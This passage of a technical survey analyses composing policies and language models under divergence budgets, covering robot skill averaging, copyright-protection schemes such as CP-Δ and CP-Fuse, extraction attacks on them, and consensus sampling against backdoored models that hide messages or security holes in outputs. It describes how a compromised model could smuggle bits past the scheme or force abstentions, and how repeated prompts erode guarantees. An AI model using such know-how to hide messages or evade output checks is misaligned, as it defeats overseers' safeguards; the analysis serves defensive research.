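where V_avg is the smoothed maximum of Q_avg. Averaging the equations for Q1 and Q2 then gives

Q_avg(s,a) = ½(r1 + r2) + γ·E[ V_avg(s′) + α·ln(1/Z(s′)) ]

This is the equation for an optimal Q-function with an extra reward, so the averaged skill is exactly the optimal policy for a robot that earns the averaged reward plus a bonus of α·ln(1/Z) for each state it enters. The bonus is largest where the two skills disagree most. Since Q_avg is never below the true optimum, the skill falls short of the optimal return by at most its expected total discounted bonus.

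If the overlap is 0.9 in every state and γ = 0.99, the total bonus is about 10 in units of α. The published theorem allows a loss of about 2,100, because D* adds up a quantity that is already a sum over future states. Haarnoja and colleagues say their bound is probably quite loose, and their results support this. Two deterministic policies that differ have infinite divergence, so the bound places no limit on the loss, but averaging the Q-functions of a method that learns deterministic policies also worked reasonably well on the cylinder task.

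The bonus disappears when γ = 0, because Q is then just the immediate reward. *Lever* (2026), which reuses stored policies by taking a weighted sum of their Q-functions, runs its main experiments in this setting. This makes the sum exact, but the method can't plan ahead.

### Distance from the base

Both theorems compare the averaged skill with the best policy for the averaged reward, not with π0. Haarnoja and colleagues measured success rates and distances from the target. They couldn't easily have measured the KL, because the normalizer is intractable for continuous motor commands and they trained a neural network to sample from the policy instead.

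A ratio cap depends on the averaged skill's probability for a whole path, divided by the base's:

π_avg(path)/π0(path) = √( R1(path)·R2(path) ) · Π 1/Z(sₜ)

where R1 and R2 are the same ratios for the two skills. If the skills have ratio caps of M1 and M2 on whole episodes, the averaged skill's cap M satisfies

ln M ≤ ½(ln M1 + ln M2) + the largest possible Σ ln(1/Z(sₜ)) along a path

The ln(1/Z) term therefore applies in every state. Over a 200-step episode, an overlap of 0.99 in every state can raise the cap by a factor of about 7.5, an overlap of 0.95 by about 29,000, and an overlap of 0.9 by about 1.4 billion.

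A path reaches these ceilings only if both skills make it as likely as their caps allow. Skills that add the same amount of Gaussian noise to different motor commands stay well below them, because their geometric average is a Gaussian centered midway between the two commands, and it is no further from a uniform base than either skill is.

Skills that each rule out something different can come much closer. Suppose a mobile robot is driving towards a pillar. At each of five steps, the base policy goes left 45% of the time, right 45% of the time and straight 10% of the time. The robot hits the pillar only if it goes straight at all five steps, which happens once in 100,000 runs under the base policy. The first skill's reward has a penalty for going right, where the floor is wet, and the second's has an equal penalty for going left, where people are working. Neither reward depends on whether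 the robot hits the pillar.

| Penalty, in units of α | Either skill hits the pillar | Averaged skill hits the pillar | KL per step, either skill | KL per step, averaged skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 32 | 0.54 nats | 0.51 nats |
| 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 3 in 4 | 0.60 nats | 1.96 nats |

With the smaller penalty, each skill still goes the wrong way 1% of the time. The averaged skill has a slightly lower KL than its components but hits the pillar 165 times as often. With the larger penalty, the averaged skill also exceeds the KL budget, and its ratio cap over the five steps rises from 20 to about 75,000.

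The overlap is the same in every state, so the bonus for disagreement is the same whatever the robot does and doesn't affect its choices. The averaged skill is therefore exactly optimal for the averaged reward in both rows, and an engineer who checked only for lost reward would find none.

### Correcting the average

The bonus does affect the robot's choices when the skills disagree in some places but not others. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) built tasks to show this in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*. In one, a point moves around a plane with three rewarded squares. The first skill earns 1 in the green square, the second earns 1 in the red square, and each earns 0.75 in the yellow square. Under the averaged reward, green and red are worth 0.5 each and yellow is worth 0.75, so the best policy goes to yellow.

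The averaged skill doesn't go there. Green and red lie in roughly the same direction from the start, so both skills and their geometric average head that way. The two skills differ only once they get close, when one goes to green and the other to red. The averaged Q-function values this area as if the robot could collect both rewards at once, which is the bonus from the equation above. Hunt and colleagues call the method compositional optimism.

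Averaging the Q-functions also failed when the two tasks were plainly incompatible. In a small grid world with one skill for going left and one for going right, the combined policy didn't commit to either direction. A simulated four-legged robot with two separate targets ended up between them.

Their remedy is to subtract the optimism. For weights b and 1 − b, they define a correction

C(s,a) = −α·γ·E[ ln Σ π1(a′|s′)^b · π2(a′|s′)^(1−b) · exp( −C(s′,a′)/α ) ]

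and prove that bQ1 + (1−b)Q2 − C is exactly the optimal Q-function for the weighted reward. Without the last factor, C would be the expected bonus for the next state alone. The factor carries the corrections for later states backwards, so the robot avoids an action now if it leads to a disagreement several steps later. A neural network can learn C from the experience that trained the original skills, without any practice on the new task.

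The corrected skill went to the yellow square. It also did better than the plain average on versions of the task with a jointed arm, a jumping ball and the four-legged robot. But the network has to learn C for every pair of skills and every weight b, which gets much harder with more than two skills. A simpler version learns C only for equal weights and scales it by 4b(1−b) for other weights. It did almost as well on every task except the point in the plane.

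The correction also gives a tighter bound on the KL from the base policy π0, at least for undiscounted episodes of fixed length. The corrected skill is optimal for the weighted reward under the original KL penalty, so it does at least as well as π0 on that objective. Its KL over an episode is therefore at most W/α, where W is the range of total reward an episode can earn. Each original skill satisfies the same bound. For the plain average, the same argument gives a bound of W/α plus the expected lost overlap, Σ ln(1/Z), because its effective reward includes the bonus.

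However, W/α is often large, and the components may be much closer to the base than that. The correction would also not help in the robot and pillar example, where the averaged skill is already optimal.

Hunt and colleagues also tested a combination that uses the largest Q-value instead of the average. They work out how well each old skill would do on the new task, then choose actions with probability proportional to exp(max Q/α). They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best of the old skills. Using the maximum does better than averaging when the tasks are incompatible, and worse when the robot could satisfy both at once.

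Taking the maximum is also safer than averaging for a ratio cap in a single state. Its normalizer is at least as large as each Q-function's own normalizer, so no action's ratio can exceed the largest ratio that one of the Q-functions would give alone. Averaging does not guarantee this. However, the cap applies to policies built from the re-evaluated Q-functions, not to the skills the robot originally learned.

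### Other combinations of rewards

An engineer may want to combine rewards in other ways, such as taking the lower of two rewards so that the robot has to satisfy both. Combining the Q-functions in the same way gives an estimate of the optimal Q-function for the combined reward. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) prove whether this estimate is too high or too low.

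| Combined reward | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Weighted average of the Q-functions | Never too low |
| Minimum (both tasks) | Minimum of the Q-functions | Never too low |
| Maximum (either task) | Maximum of the Q-functions | Never too high |

In each case, a second bound limits the size of the estimate's error to at most the optimal value of an auxiliary task, and so to at most the largest reward in that task divided by 1 − γ. For an equal-weight average, the auxiliary reward is γ·α·E[ln(1/Z(s′))], the discounted bonus from before, so Haarnoja and colleagues' lemma is a special case. The results hold for random transitions and for rewards in any state. Todorov's exact mixtures correspond to a softened version of the maximum and need more restrictive conditions.

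Taking the minimum for safety can still give an estimate that is too optimistic, as averaging can, because the best future for one task may be incompatible with the best future for the other. Like Haarnoja and colleagues' theorems, these bounds apply to the value of the combined task, not to the distance from π0.

The 2022 paper gives an exact correction for any combination of rewards. It treats the uncorrected combined skill as a new base and learns the rest as a separate task, whose reward includes terms that cancel the change of base. The final policy is therefore the one the engineer would get by penalizing divergence from π0 all along. The series of KL budgets discussed earlier also resets the reference policy each round, but without such terms. If the engineer left them out here, the budget would limit divergence from the combined skill, however far that was from π0.

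### Newer methods

*Compose Your Policies!* (2025) applies the idea to diffusion policies, which generate a robot's movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. At each step, such a policy computes a score, the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. A weighted average of two policies' scores steers the robot towards movements that are likely under both, and the method searches for the best weights without further training. The score doesn't depend on the normalizer Z, which is the same for every action. This is convenient, but it lets the robot combine two policies that barely overlap without computing a number that would reveal the poor overlap.

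Other methods keep the skills separate and turn each hazard into a constraint. In *Composable Model-Free RL for Navigation with Input-Affine Systems* (2026), a robot learns one value function for reaching its goal and one for each obstacle. At each moment it solves a small optimization problem to choose an action that moves it towards the goal, subject to a speed limit and one constraint per obstacle. Unlike a term in an average, a constraint can't be outweighed by a strong preference for the goal.

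Constraints can still conflict. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a robot can satisfy a separate safety condition for each obstacle and still not be safe from all of them together. It therefore combines the conditions into one, using a smooth function that never exceeds the smallest. Any position that passes the combined condition keeps the robot clear of every obstacle included in that condition. A robot with constraints for the wet floor and the people, but none for the pillar, would still drive straight on.

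## Two models combined to prevent copying

Averaging the robot skills tended to produce actions that both skills allowed, which in the pillar example meant a crash. Copyright protection uses the same effect on purpose. If two language models are trained on different texts, each may memorize passages that were not in the other's training data. A combination that keeps only what both models are likely to write should lose those passages.

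### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a definition and an algorithm. In US law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. So they compare a model p with a "safe" model that had no access to the work C during training. The model p is k-near access-free (k-NAF) on a prompt x if

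Δ( p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x) ) ≤ k for every protected work C

where Δ is either the max-divergence or the KL divergence. The logarithms have base 2, so k is in bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

With the max-divergence, a budget of k bits means that any event E has probability at most 2^k·safe_C(E|x). Let E be the event that the output is substantially similar to C. A model trained without C can produce such an output only by chance, and that chance should shrink exponentially with the length of C. If the safe model gives a 100-token passage a probability of 2⁻³²⁰, a budget of 100 bits keeps the probability of copying it to at most 2⁻²²⁰. If the prompt contains the passage and asks for a copy, the safe model is also likely to produce it, so the definition permits the copy.

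With KL, Vyas and colleagues need an extra condition. The log-ratio of p to the safe model must stay within a fraction a of its average, except with probability δ. Then

p(E|x) ≤ 2^((1+a)k) · safe_C(E|x) + δ

For the rare-event policy from the first section, δ is about 1 in 5, so this bound is no tighter than the KL ceiling.

### Taking the smaller of two probabilities

Training a separate safe model for every protected work is impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data into two parts and train two models, q1 and q2, one on each part. If each work appears in only one training item, at least one of the two models was not trained on it. So a model p that is close to both q1 and q2 is close to a safe model for every work. In the earlier sections, engineers trusted one base and doubted the components, whereas here each component is the trusted base for the works it was not trained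 on.

Their algorithm, CP-Δ, has one version for each divergence:

- For the ratio cap, p(y) = min( q1(y), q2(y) ) / Z.
- For KL, p(y) = √( q1(y)·q2(y) ) / Z, which is the equal-weight geometric average.

The bound for the first version takes two steps. The smaller probability is never more than either one, so p(y) ≤ q_i(y)/Z for both models, and k ≤ log(1/Z). To find Z, write the difference between two numbers as their sum minus twice the smaller:

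Σ |q1 − q2| = Σ (q1 + q2 − 2·min(q1, q2)) = 2 − 2Z

The total variation distance, TV, is half the left-hand side, so Z = 1 − TV. Therefore

k ≤ −log(1 − TV)

No other combination has a lower cap. If p ≤ M·q1 and p ≤ M·q2 for every output, then p ≤ M·min(q1, q2). Summing over all outputs gives 1 ≤ M·Z, where Z is the sum of min(q1, q2), so M is at least 1/Z.

For the geometric average, the normalizer identity from the section on language models makes KL(p‖q1) and KL(p‖q2) add up to 2·log(1/Z). Neither divergence can be negative, so the larger is at most the sum. The squared Hellinger distance is H² = 1 − Σ√(q1·q2), which makes Z = 1 − H². Therefore

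k ≤ −2·log(1 − H²)

The factor of 2 is pessimistic when the two divergences are similar, since their average is only log(1/Z).

Vyas and colleagues illustrate the method with two models that each recite a different memorized work half the time and otherwise follow the same distribution q. Neither model produces the other's work. Both versions of CP-Δ then return q exactly and never recite either work. TV and H² are both one half, and every remaining output has twice the probability it had under q1 or q2.

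Another of their examples shows how the versions differ. Suppose q1 produces work A once in 1,000 outputs and work B once in a million, q2 does the reverse, and they agree on everything else. Taking the minimum produces each work about once in a million outputs, the safe model's rate. The geometric average produces each work about once in 32,000 outputs, 32 times the safe rate, although it is less than 0.002 nats from either model.

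If a work can appear in up to m training items, the developer needs m + 1 parts, so that at least one part lacks it. The combined model takes the smallest of the m + 1 probabilities, so Z can only fall as models are added.

Computing Z for whole texts is impractical, so Vyas and colleagues also propose a sampling version, CP-k. It draws outputs from any model p and returns the first one for which log(p/q) is at most a threshold k for every safe model q. If a draw passes with probability ν, the result is within k + log(1/ν) bits of the safe models. The log(1/ν) term appears because filtering can multiply an output's probability by 1/ν, the expected number of draws, as with the quantilizers. Lowering k also lowers ν, so the bound stops improving at a limit set by the distance between the two safe models. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (Chen, Kairouz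 and colleagues, 2024) found that with a threshold of 1, most of the resulting bounds were still above 1.

### Experiments on images and text

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on an image generator. They added many copies of two images to a standard dataset, so that the copies made up about 2% of it. They then trained one model on the full dataset and two on separate halves. With a threshold of 500 bits, the filter rejected 3.5% of outputs. None of 2,000 images from the filtered model copied either of the two added images.

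The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. A bound of 501 bits allows a probability to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵¹. The bound still rules out verbatim copies, because a safe model would produce a given image with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. But it does not limit events that are more likely than 2⁻⁵⁰¹ under the safe model, which could include a loose resemblance. The filter worked because the log-ratios of copies and of ordinary images fell into two separate groups, with the threshold between them.

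For text, Vyas and colleagues applied CP-Δ one token at a time to two models with 350 million parameters each. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. Their loss was 3.16 with the minimum and 3.13 with the geometric average, compared with 3.20 for the originals. The average k per token was 0.228 bits for the minimum and 0.058 for the geometric average, while the average entropy of a token was about 3.2 bits. If these averages held everywhere, the probability of copying a passage would fall exponentially with its length, though they call this a crude interpretation.

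They did not measure the overlap on long texts, but the per-token figure suggests it could be very small. An average of 0.228 bits corresponds to an overlap of about 85% at each token. These overlaps multiply to about 1 in 7 million over 100 tokens, and to less than 1 in 10⁶⁸ over 1,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues estimated the KL for whole passages directly, by combining models based on GPT-2 token by token, sampling from the result and averaging the log-ratios. The estimated k grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

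A total of 228 bits over 1,000 tokens is enough for about 70 tokens of verbatim copying if it is all concentrated in one passage. A budget on the whole text does not prevent this, just as a budget on a whole episode does not restrict where in the episode a policy diverges.

### Why token-by-token combination can still copy

The average k per token also doesn't show what happens inside a memorized passage. Suppose q1 outputs a 100-token passage with a probability of 99%, so it gives each next token a probability of about 99.99%. The other model, q2, was not trained on the passage and gives each token in it a probability of 10%. Whenever q1 departs from the passage, it continues as q2 would.

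If we could take the minimum over whole texts, the passage would get a probability of less than 1 in 10⁹⁶. Taken token by token, the minimum is 0.1 for the memorized token and about 0.0001 for all other tokens combined. After normalization, the memorized token gets 99.9%, and the combined model recites the whole passage about 90% of the time. Inside the passage, k is 3.3 bits per token, about 14 times the average that Vyas and colleagues measured.

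The geometric average gives each memorized token a probability of about 97%, so sampling would reproduce the whole passage only 5% of the time, but a decoder that always picks the most likely token would reproduce it every time.

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, address this by keeping track of the text so far. Their method, CP-Fuse, chooses each token's distribution to minimize the larger of two quantities, one for each model. Each quantity is the log-ratio accumulated over the text so far plus the expected log-ratio of the next token. They prove that the best distribution has the form

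log p = α·log q1 + β·log q2 + constant

with weights α and β that are never negative and change at every token. Fixing both weights at ½ gives the token-by-token geometric average.

CP-Fuse also has a proven balancing property. If the text so far is likelier under q1 than under q2, then either the two models' expected log-probabilities for the text are equal once the next token is included, or CP-Fuse follows q2 alone. In the example above, it follows q2 alone after four memorized tokens in a row, and each further memorized token then has a probability of 10%.

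To test this, Abad and colleagues overtrained pairs of models, each on its own 3,000 samples, until the models reproduced their training data. The table gives the length in characters of exact copies from the first half of the data, averaged over the worst 5% of outputs.

| Task | Model that memorized the data | CP-Δ, token by token | CP-Fuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1,470 | 273 | 70 |
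| Abstracts of mathematics papers | 1,398 | 342 | 56 |
| Stories | 1,316 | 37 | 28 |

CP-Fuse wrote code that passed about as many tests as the original models' code, and its stories were as fluent as theirs. Token-by-token CP-Δ worked well on stories but not on code or abstracts. Chen and colleagues found that token-by-token CP-Δ reduced memorization effectively in their test, but they measured edit distance from the originals, whereas Abad and colleagues looked at the longest copies. The models Abad and colleagues used had also memorized their data thoroughly, and the decoder always chose the most likely token, which is the worst case in the example above.

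CP-Fuse has no proven limit on k. It also needs a clean split of the data, because it cannot remove a passage that both models have memorized.

### Adding a shared base

The guarantees so far are relative to q1 and q2. If both models would cause some harm E, CP-Δ only limits the probability of E to a multiple of its probability under q1 and q2. To limit harm relative to a trusted base π0, an engineer also needs q1 and q2 to stay within a limit relative to π0.

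Suppose q1 ≤ M1·π0 and q2 ≤ M2·π0 for every output. The smaller of q1 and q2 is then at most min(M1, M2)·π0, and dividing by Z gives

p(y) ≤ min(M1, M2) / (1 − TV) · π0(y)

When two models are combined by taking the minimum of their probabilities, the combined model's cap is the smaller of the two caps divided by the overlap. With caps of 10 and 1,000 and an overlap of one half, that cap is 20. An equal mixture of the two can have a cap of up to 505. The geometric average has a cap of 100 divided by its own overlap, which is at least as large as the minimum's.

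A small overlap is again the danger. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the overlap is 1%, and the minimum gives C all the probability, as the geometric average did. Taking the minimum of two quantilizers gives the same policy as multiplying them.

Small KL budgets on the two components are enough to limit the combined policy's probability of E. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy within ε nats of π0 is at most √(ε/2) from it in total variation distance, so two such policies are at most √(2ε) apart. The combined policy's probability of E is then at most the smaller of the two components' probabilities, divided by 1 − √(2ε). With budgets of 0.1 nats, each component can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 1.2%, and the combination can raise it to at most 2.2%. For budgets of 0.5 nats or more, this argument gives no limit.

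*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a single base from the start, a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text. It combines this model with a capable but risky one and limits the total divergence from the safe model over the whole output. This budget is fixed in advance, so it does not grow with the length of the text. Like the original definition, though, it applies to each prompt separately.

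### Repeated prompts

Aloni Cohen (2026) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness does not rule out verbatim copying. For one theorem, about CP-Δ with the minimum, where k depends on the prompt, he constructs a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. When the prompt is such a description, the model that saw the work returns it with certainty, and the other model gives it a tiny positive probability. The minimum of the two probabilities is zero for every other output, so after normalization the combined model returns the work with certainty. The bound still holds, but k for that prompt is so large that the bound has no effect. The arithmetic is the same as for the memorized passage.

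A fixed k for all prompts would exclude that construction, but not one in which the safe model outputs random bits, independent of any work. For a whole number k, Cohen's model outputs k bits of its training data when the prompt is a number that marks a position in the data, and random bits otherwise. The safe model gives any particular string of k bits a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, and Cohen's model gives it at most 1, so the ratio never exceeds 2ᵏ. About L/k prompts extract a data set of L bits verbatim. The prompts don't depend on the data, so the person who writes them needs no knowledge of it.

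The construction also works when k is less than one bit. The model then outputs a single bit that is correct with probability 2ᵏ/2 instead of one half. With k = 0.1, the bit is correct about 53.6% of the time, and a majority vote over roughly a thousand answers gives the correct bit with 99% confidence.

The per-output budget allows this because ratio caps multiply, so the joint cap over n independent responses is 2^(kn). The safe model would produce all L bits by chance with probability 2⁻ᴸ, but after L/k responses the joint cap is 2ᴸ, so the bound allows the full copy to appear with probability 1. A KL budget of k bits per response allows it too, because a model that keeps every ratio at or below 2^k has a KL divergence of at most k bits.

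Cohen calls a training method tainted if one fixed user, given only the unprotected ideas of a work, can get a copy of some training item more than 99% of the time, whatever the data set. He argues that any good definition of copyright protection should exclude tainted methods, but near access-freeness does not. He built his models to make this point and acknowledges that near access-freeness may still be useful protection in many natural settings.

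### Limiting the training instead of the output

Cohen's alternative relies on differential privacy, a limit on how much any single training item can influence the result of training. A randomized training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ by one item and any set S of possible models,

Pr[ train(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ train(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

This also caps a ratio, apart from the small allowance δ, but the cap applies to the trained model rather than to a single output. The same cap covers anything a user later does with the model, however many prompts they send.

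Differential privacy with δ = 0 implies near access-freeness with the same budget, relative to the same training method without the work. The converse fails because differential privacy limits ratios in both directions. In the example with works A and B, one model produced A 1,000 times as often as the other, so any single model must differ from one of them by a factor of at least √1000, or about 32. CP-Δ can still be near access-free because it may produce a memorized work much less often than the model that memorized it. It also doesn't need noise added during training, which usually reduces accuracy. But Chen and colleagues point out that the budgets reported by Vyas and colleagues range from about 10 to 1,000, and it is unclear whether differential privacy would reduce accuracy more than CP-Δ at budgets that large.

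Cohen's guarantee covers careful users. For each protected work c, imagine that the developer had trained the model without c or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in every such case, they would produce something similar to c, or to a work that was never in the data, with probability at most β. The data set must also be "golden", which means that at most one item in it derives from any protected work. If the training is differentially private, the user's probability of copying any protected work is then at most

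κ = (e^ε·N + 1)·β + N·δ

where N is the number of protected works from which the data derives.

The proof adds up the risks of copying individual works. Removing a work from a golden data set removes at most one item, so the real probability of copying that work is at most e^ε·β + δ. There are N such works, and works outside the data add at most β in total.

In Cohen's example, ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0. A user who accepts a one-in-ten risk of copying then needs β to be about 3 in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million, which seems to leave out the factor e^5. He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, and 3 in a billion is still within that range. A professional author who wants a risk of one in a billion would need a β of about 3 in 10¹⁷, which is far below it. With ε = 1 and 20,000 works, a 1% risk needs a β of about 2 in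 ten million.

The factor N is pessimistic, because most of the works have nothing to do with what a given user is writing. The conditions are hard to meet. Cohen thinks a golden data set of tens of thousands of items, which would suit fine-tuning, is feasible but expensive. He calls one large enough to pre-train a large model hopeless. Nobody, including the user, can check that a user is blameless.

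## Consensus sampling: several models and the option to abstain

CP-Δ keeps what two models are both likely to write, then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Consensus sampling also keeps this overlap but does not rescale it. Instead, the method abstains when the overlap is too small, so a small overlap reduces the number of answers the user gets rather than raising the probability of harm.

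Kalai (2025) developed consensus sampling with the cryptographers Yael Kalai and Or Zamir and presented it in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It is meant for harms that nobody can reliably detect by inspecting an output, such as a hidden security hole in a program or a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking picture of a cat. A filter would have to recognize such outputs, but consensus sampling only compares the probabilities that different models give them. A generative model, unlike a person, can compute how likely it was to produce a particular picture. If one model gives the picture a far higher probability than another does, that is a warning sign.

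### The algorithm

For k models and one prompt, let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives to output y. The developer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. Let f(y) be the average of all k probabilities, and let g(y) be the average of the s smallest.

In each round, the algorithm picks one of the k models at random and draws an output y from it. It then computes the probability each model assigns to y and returns y with probability g(y)/f(y). Otherwise, it starts another round. After R failed rounds, it abstains.

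The ratio g/f is never above 1, because the average of the smallest numbers can't exceed the average of all the numbers. It is 1 when every model gives y the same probability. With three models and s = 2, it is 0 when only one of them could have produced y. Setting s = k makes the ratio 1 for every output, which gives the ordinary mixture. With s = 1, g is the minimum, so an output is ruled out if any single model gives it probability zero.

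### Why the risk bound needs no overlap

In one round, the algorithm draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). Over R rounds, the probability of returning y is at most R·g(y). Now let U be any set of unsafe outputs and S any group of s models. For the algorithm's output distribution q,

q(U) ≤ R · Σ g(y) ≤ R · (1/s) · Σ p_i(U)

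where the first sum is over the outputs in U and the second is over the models in S. The second inequality holds because, for each y, the s smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities of the s models in S. Since S can be any group of s models, it can be the s safest. The risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever the other models do. The developer doesn't need to know which models are safe, or which outputs are in U.

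A mixture stays within budget when all its components do, but a single bad component adds risk in proportion to its weight. Suppose two models write a hidden security hole one time in a billion and a third always writes one. An equal mixture of the three writes it about a third of the time, while consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 writes it at most once in 100 million responses.

The bound can also be explained by a procedure that has exactly the same output distribution as the algorithm. The procedure starts with R drafts, each from a safe model picked at random. Someone who controls all the other models can influence only which draft the system returns, or whether it returns one at all. That is a choice among R + 1 options, which carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, so with R = 10 a compromised model can smuggle at most about 3.5 bits into one response.

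### Two models that share only a harmful response

In the earlier example, one model gives 99% to response A and 1% to the harmful response C, while the other gives 99% to B and 1% to C. With k = 2 and s = 1, the algorithm always rejects A and B, because each has probability zero under one of the models. It draws C in 1% of rounds and always accepts it.

| Rule | A or B | C | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
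| Pick a model at random | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 10 | 0% | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 100 | 0% | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| Rescale, or retry until something passes | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For R = 10, the bound is ten times 1%, or 10%, which is nearly exact here. The mixture does better than consensus sampling in this example because it always answers and causes C only 1% of the time. Consensus sampling has an advantage only when some models are riskier than others, and here both are equally risky.

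Abstention makes the system answer less often, but when it does answer, the output has distribution g/Z, where Z is the sum of g over all outputs. Rescaling would produce exactly the same distribution. For two models and s = 1, it is the rescaled minimum that CP-Δ uses. Vyas and colleagues reach the same distribution with a smoothed version of their filter, which draws an output from one model, accepts it with probability equal to the other model's probability for it divided by the first's, capped at 1, and repeats until it accepts. Consensus sampling differs from that filter in stopping after at most R rounds.

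The guarantee therefore applies to each call separately. A user who sends the same prompt up to ten times, retrying after each abstention, turns R = 10 into R = 100, and one who never gives up gets C with certainty. A developer could prevent this by counting rounds across repeated prompts. The method's inventors acknowledge that risk and leaked information accumulate over repeated calls.

No rule can avoid the trade-off between risk and abstention. A rule's worst-case multiplier is the largest factor by which its risk can exceed the average risk of any s models. Any rule that always answers, other than g/Z, must give some output y a probability above g(y)/Z. Its multiplier is then above 1/Z relative to the s models that give y the least probability. If a rule answers only a fraction p of the time, its multiplier is at least p/Z. So a rule with a multiplier of at most m can answer at most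 m·Z of the time. In the example, Z is 1%, so a rule with a multiplier of 10 can answer at most 10% of the time.

### Components that share a base

Suppose that at least s of the models have a ratio cap of M relative to a trusted base π0. Each of those models causes U with probability at most M·π0(U), so the risk bound gives

q(U) ≤ R · M · π0(U)

The remaining models need no cap. With rescaling, the corresponding factor is M/Z, which the developer can't limit in advance because Z depends on how much the models agree.

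When the only action the two 0.1-quantilizers share is a catastrophe with a base probability of one in a million, their product always causes it. Consensus sampling with s = 1 and R = 10 causes it with probability at most 1 in 10,000 per call, and nearly always abstains. If the proxies are instead independent and the shared set has a base probability of 1%, Z is 10% and it answers about 65% of the time.

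The KL of the output from π0 is infinite, because the output can abstain and the base never does. We can fix this by adding abstention to the base, with probability 1/(RM + 1), and scaling its other probabilities down so that the total is still 1. Relative to this extended base, the output has a ratio cap of RM + 1, so its KL is at most ln(RM + 1). With R = M = 10, this bound is about 4.6 nats, twice the 2.3 nats for a single quantilizer.

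If the components have only KL budgets, the rare-event ceiling applies to each of them, and running R rounds multiplies that ceiling by R. With budgets of 0.1 nats, each component can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 1.2%, and ten rounds can raise it to about 12%. This guarantee is weak, but it doesn't get worse when the components disagree.

### How often it abstains

The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Unlike the risk bound, this probability depends on how much the models overlap, and a bad model can raise it by making Z smaller. With two models and s = 1, if the bad model puts all its probability on outputs that the good model never produces, Z is zero and the system never answers.

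A majority of safe models prevents this. Let a = k − s be the number of models that might be bad, and suppose s is more than half of k. Choose any a + 1 of the safe models. For each output y, the s models that give y the least probability must include at least one of these, because s + (a + 1) is more than k. So the s-th smallest probability is at least the minimum over the chosen models. Since g(y) is at least the s-th smallest probability divided by s,

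Z ≥ Δ/s, and the probability of abstaining is at most (1 − Δ/s)^R

where Δ is the overlap of the chosen models, meaning the sum over all outputs of their smallest probability. For example, if two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, Z is at least 10%. The system then abstains at most 35% of the time with R = 10 and at most 4% with R = 30, but the risk multiplier also rises from 10 to 30.

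A simpler method would give each output the median of the k models' probabilities, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. If most of the models are safe, the method's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. The developer would have to know that overlap to know whether the system was safe, and there is no known efficient way to sample from the median distribution.

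Consensus sampling was tested on synthetic distributions and on image generation, with 30 prompts. A mixture gave an unsafe output a third of the time, while consensus sampling gave none. It abstained 37% of the time with R = 1 and never with R = 4. Zero unsafe outputs in 30 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, and 11 abstentions in 30 with a rate anywhere from 20% to 56%. If Z were the same for every prompt, an abstention rate of 37% with R = 1 would imply about 2% with R = 4, so seeing none in 30 is unsurprising.

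### Long outputs

The per-token figures from Vyas and colleagues imply an overlap of about 1 in 7 million for a 100-token text. At that overlap, the algorithm would need about 5 million rounds to answer half the time. The risk bound would then stay below 1 in 1,000 only if the safest models produced unsafe output less than once in 5 billion responses.

Running the algorithm on each token separately doesn't avoid this. With an overlap of 85% and two rounds per token, the system finishes a 100-token text about 10% of the time. The risk multiplier is 1.15 per token, which compounds to about 1.2 million for the whole text.

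The requirement is more plausible than it sounds for the harms the method targets. Kalai says that today's models may have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and a bound of ten times that, or 50%, isn't very useful. But an aligned model should be exponentially unlikely to write a particular hidden message by accident, so even a large multiplier leaves that risk small.

Overlap may also shrink more slowly than we would expect from the per-token figures. Two models might prefer different punctuation, but once the first half of a text follows one convention, both are likely to continue it. For yes-or-no decisions, or tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas, overlap can be high from the start.

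Developers could also design for overlap. One proposal is to use a common reference, a small model that is unlikely to hide harmful content. Larger models could give it short hints, check its answers, or be trained to stay close to it. Another option is to multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1, which makes the system abstain less often but raises the risk bound to 2^L·R times the safe models' risk. The argument for accepting the higher bound is that a bad model that doesn't know the safe models' distributions would rarely reach it. This seems plausible but is not proven.

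### Whether enough models are safe

The risk bound does not apply if fewer than s models are safe on a given prompt. It protects well against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model, because the attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, but less well against jailbreaks, because some prompts work on many models at once.

Models also tend to make the same ordinary mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Consensus sampling would have had the same problem, since a wrong answer that most models favour has a high g.

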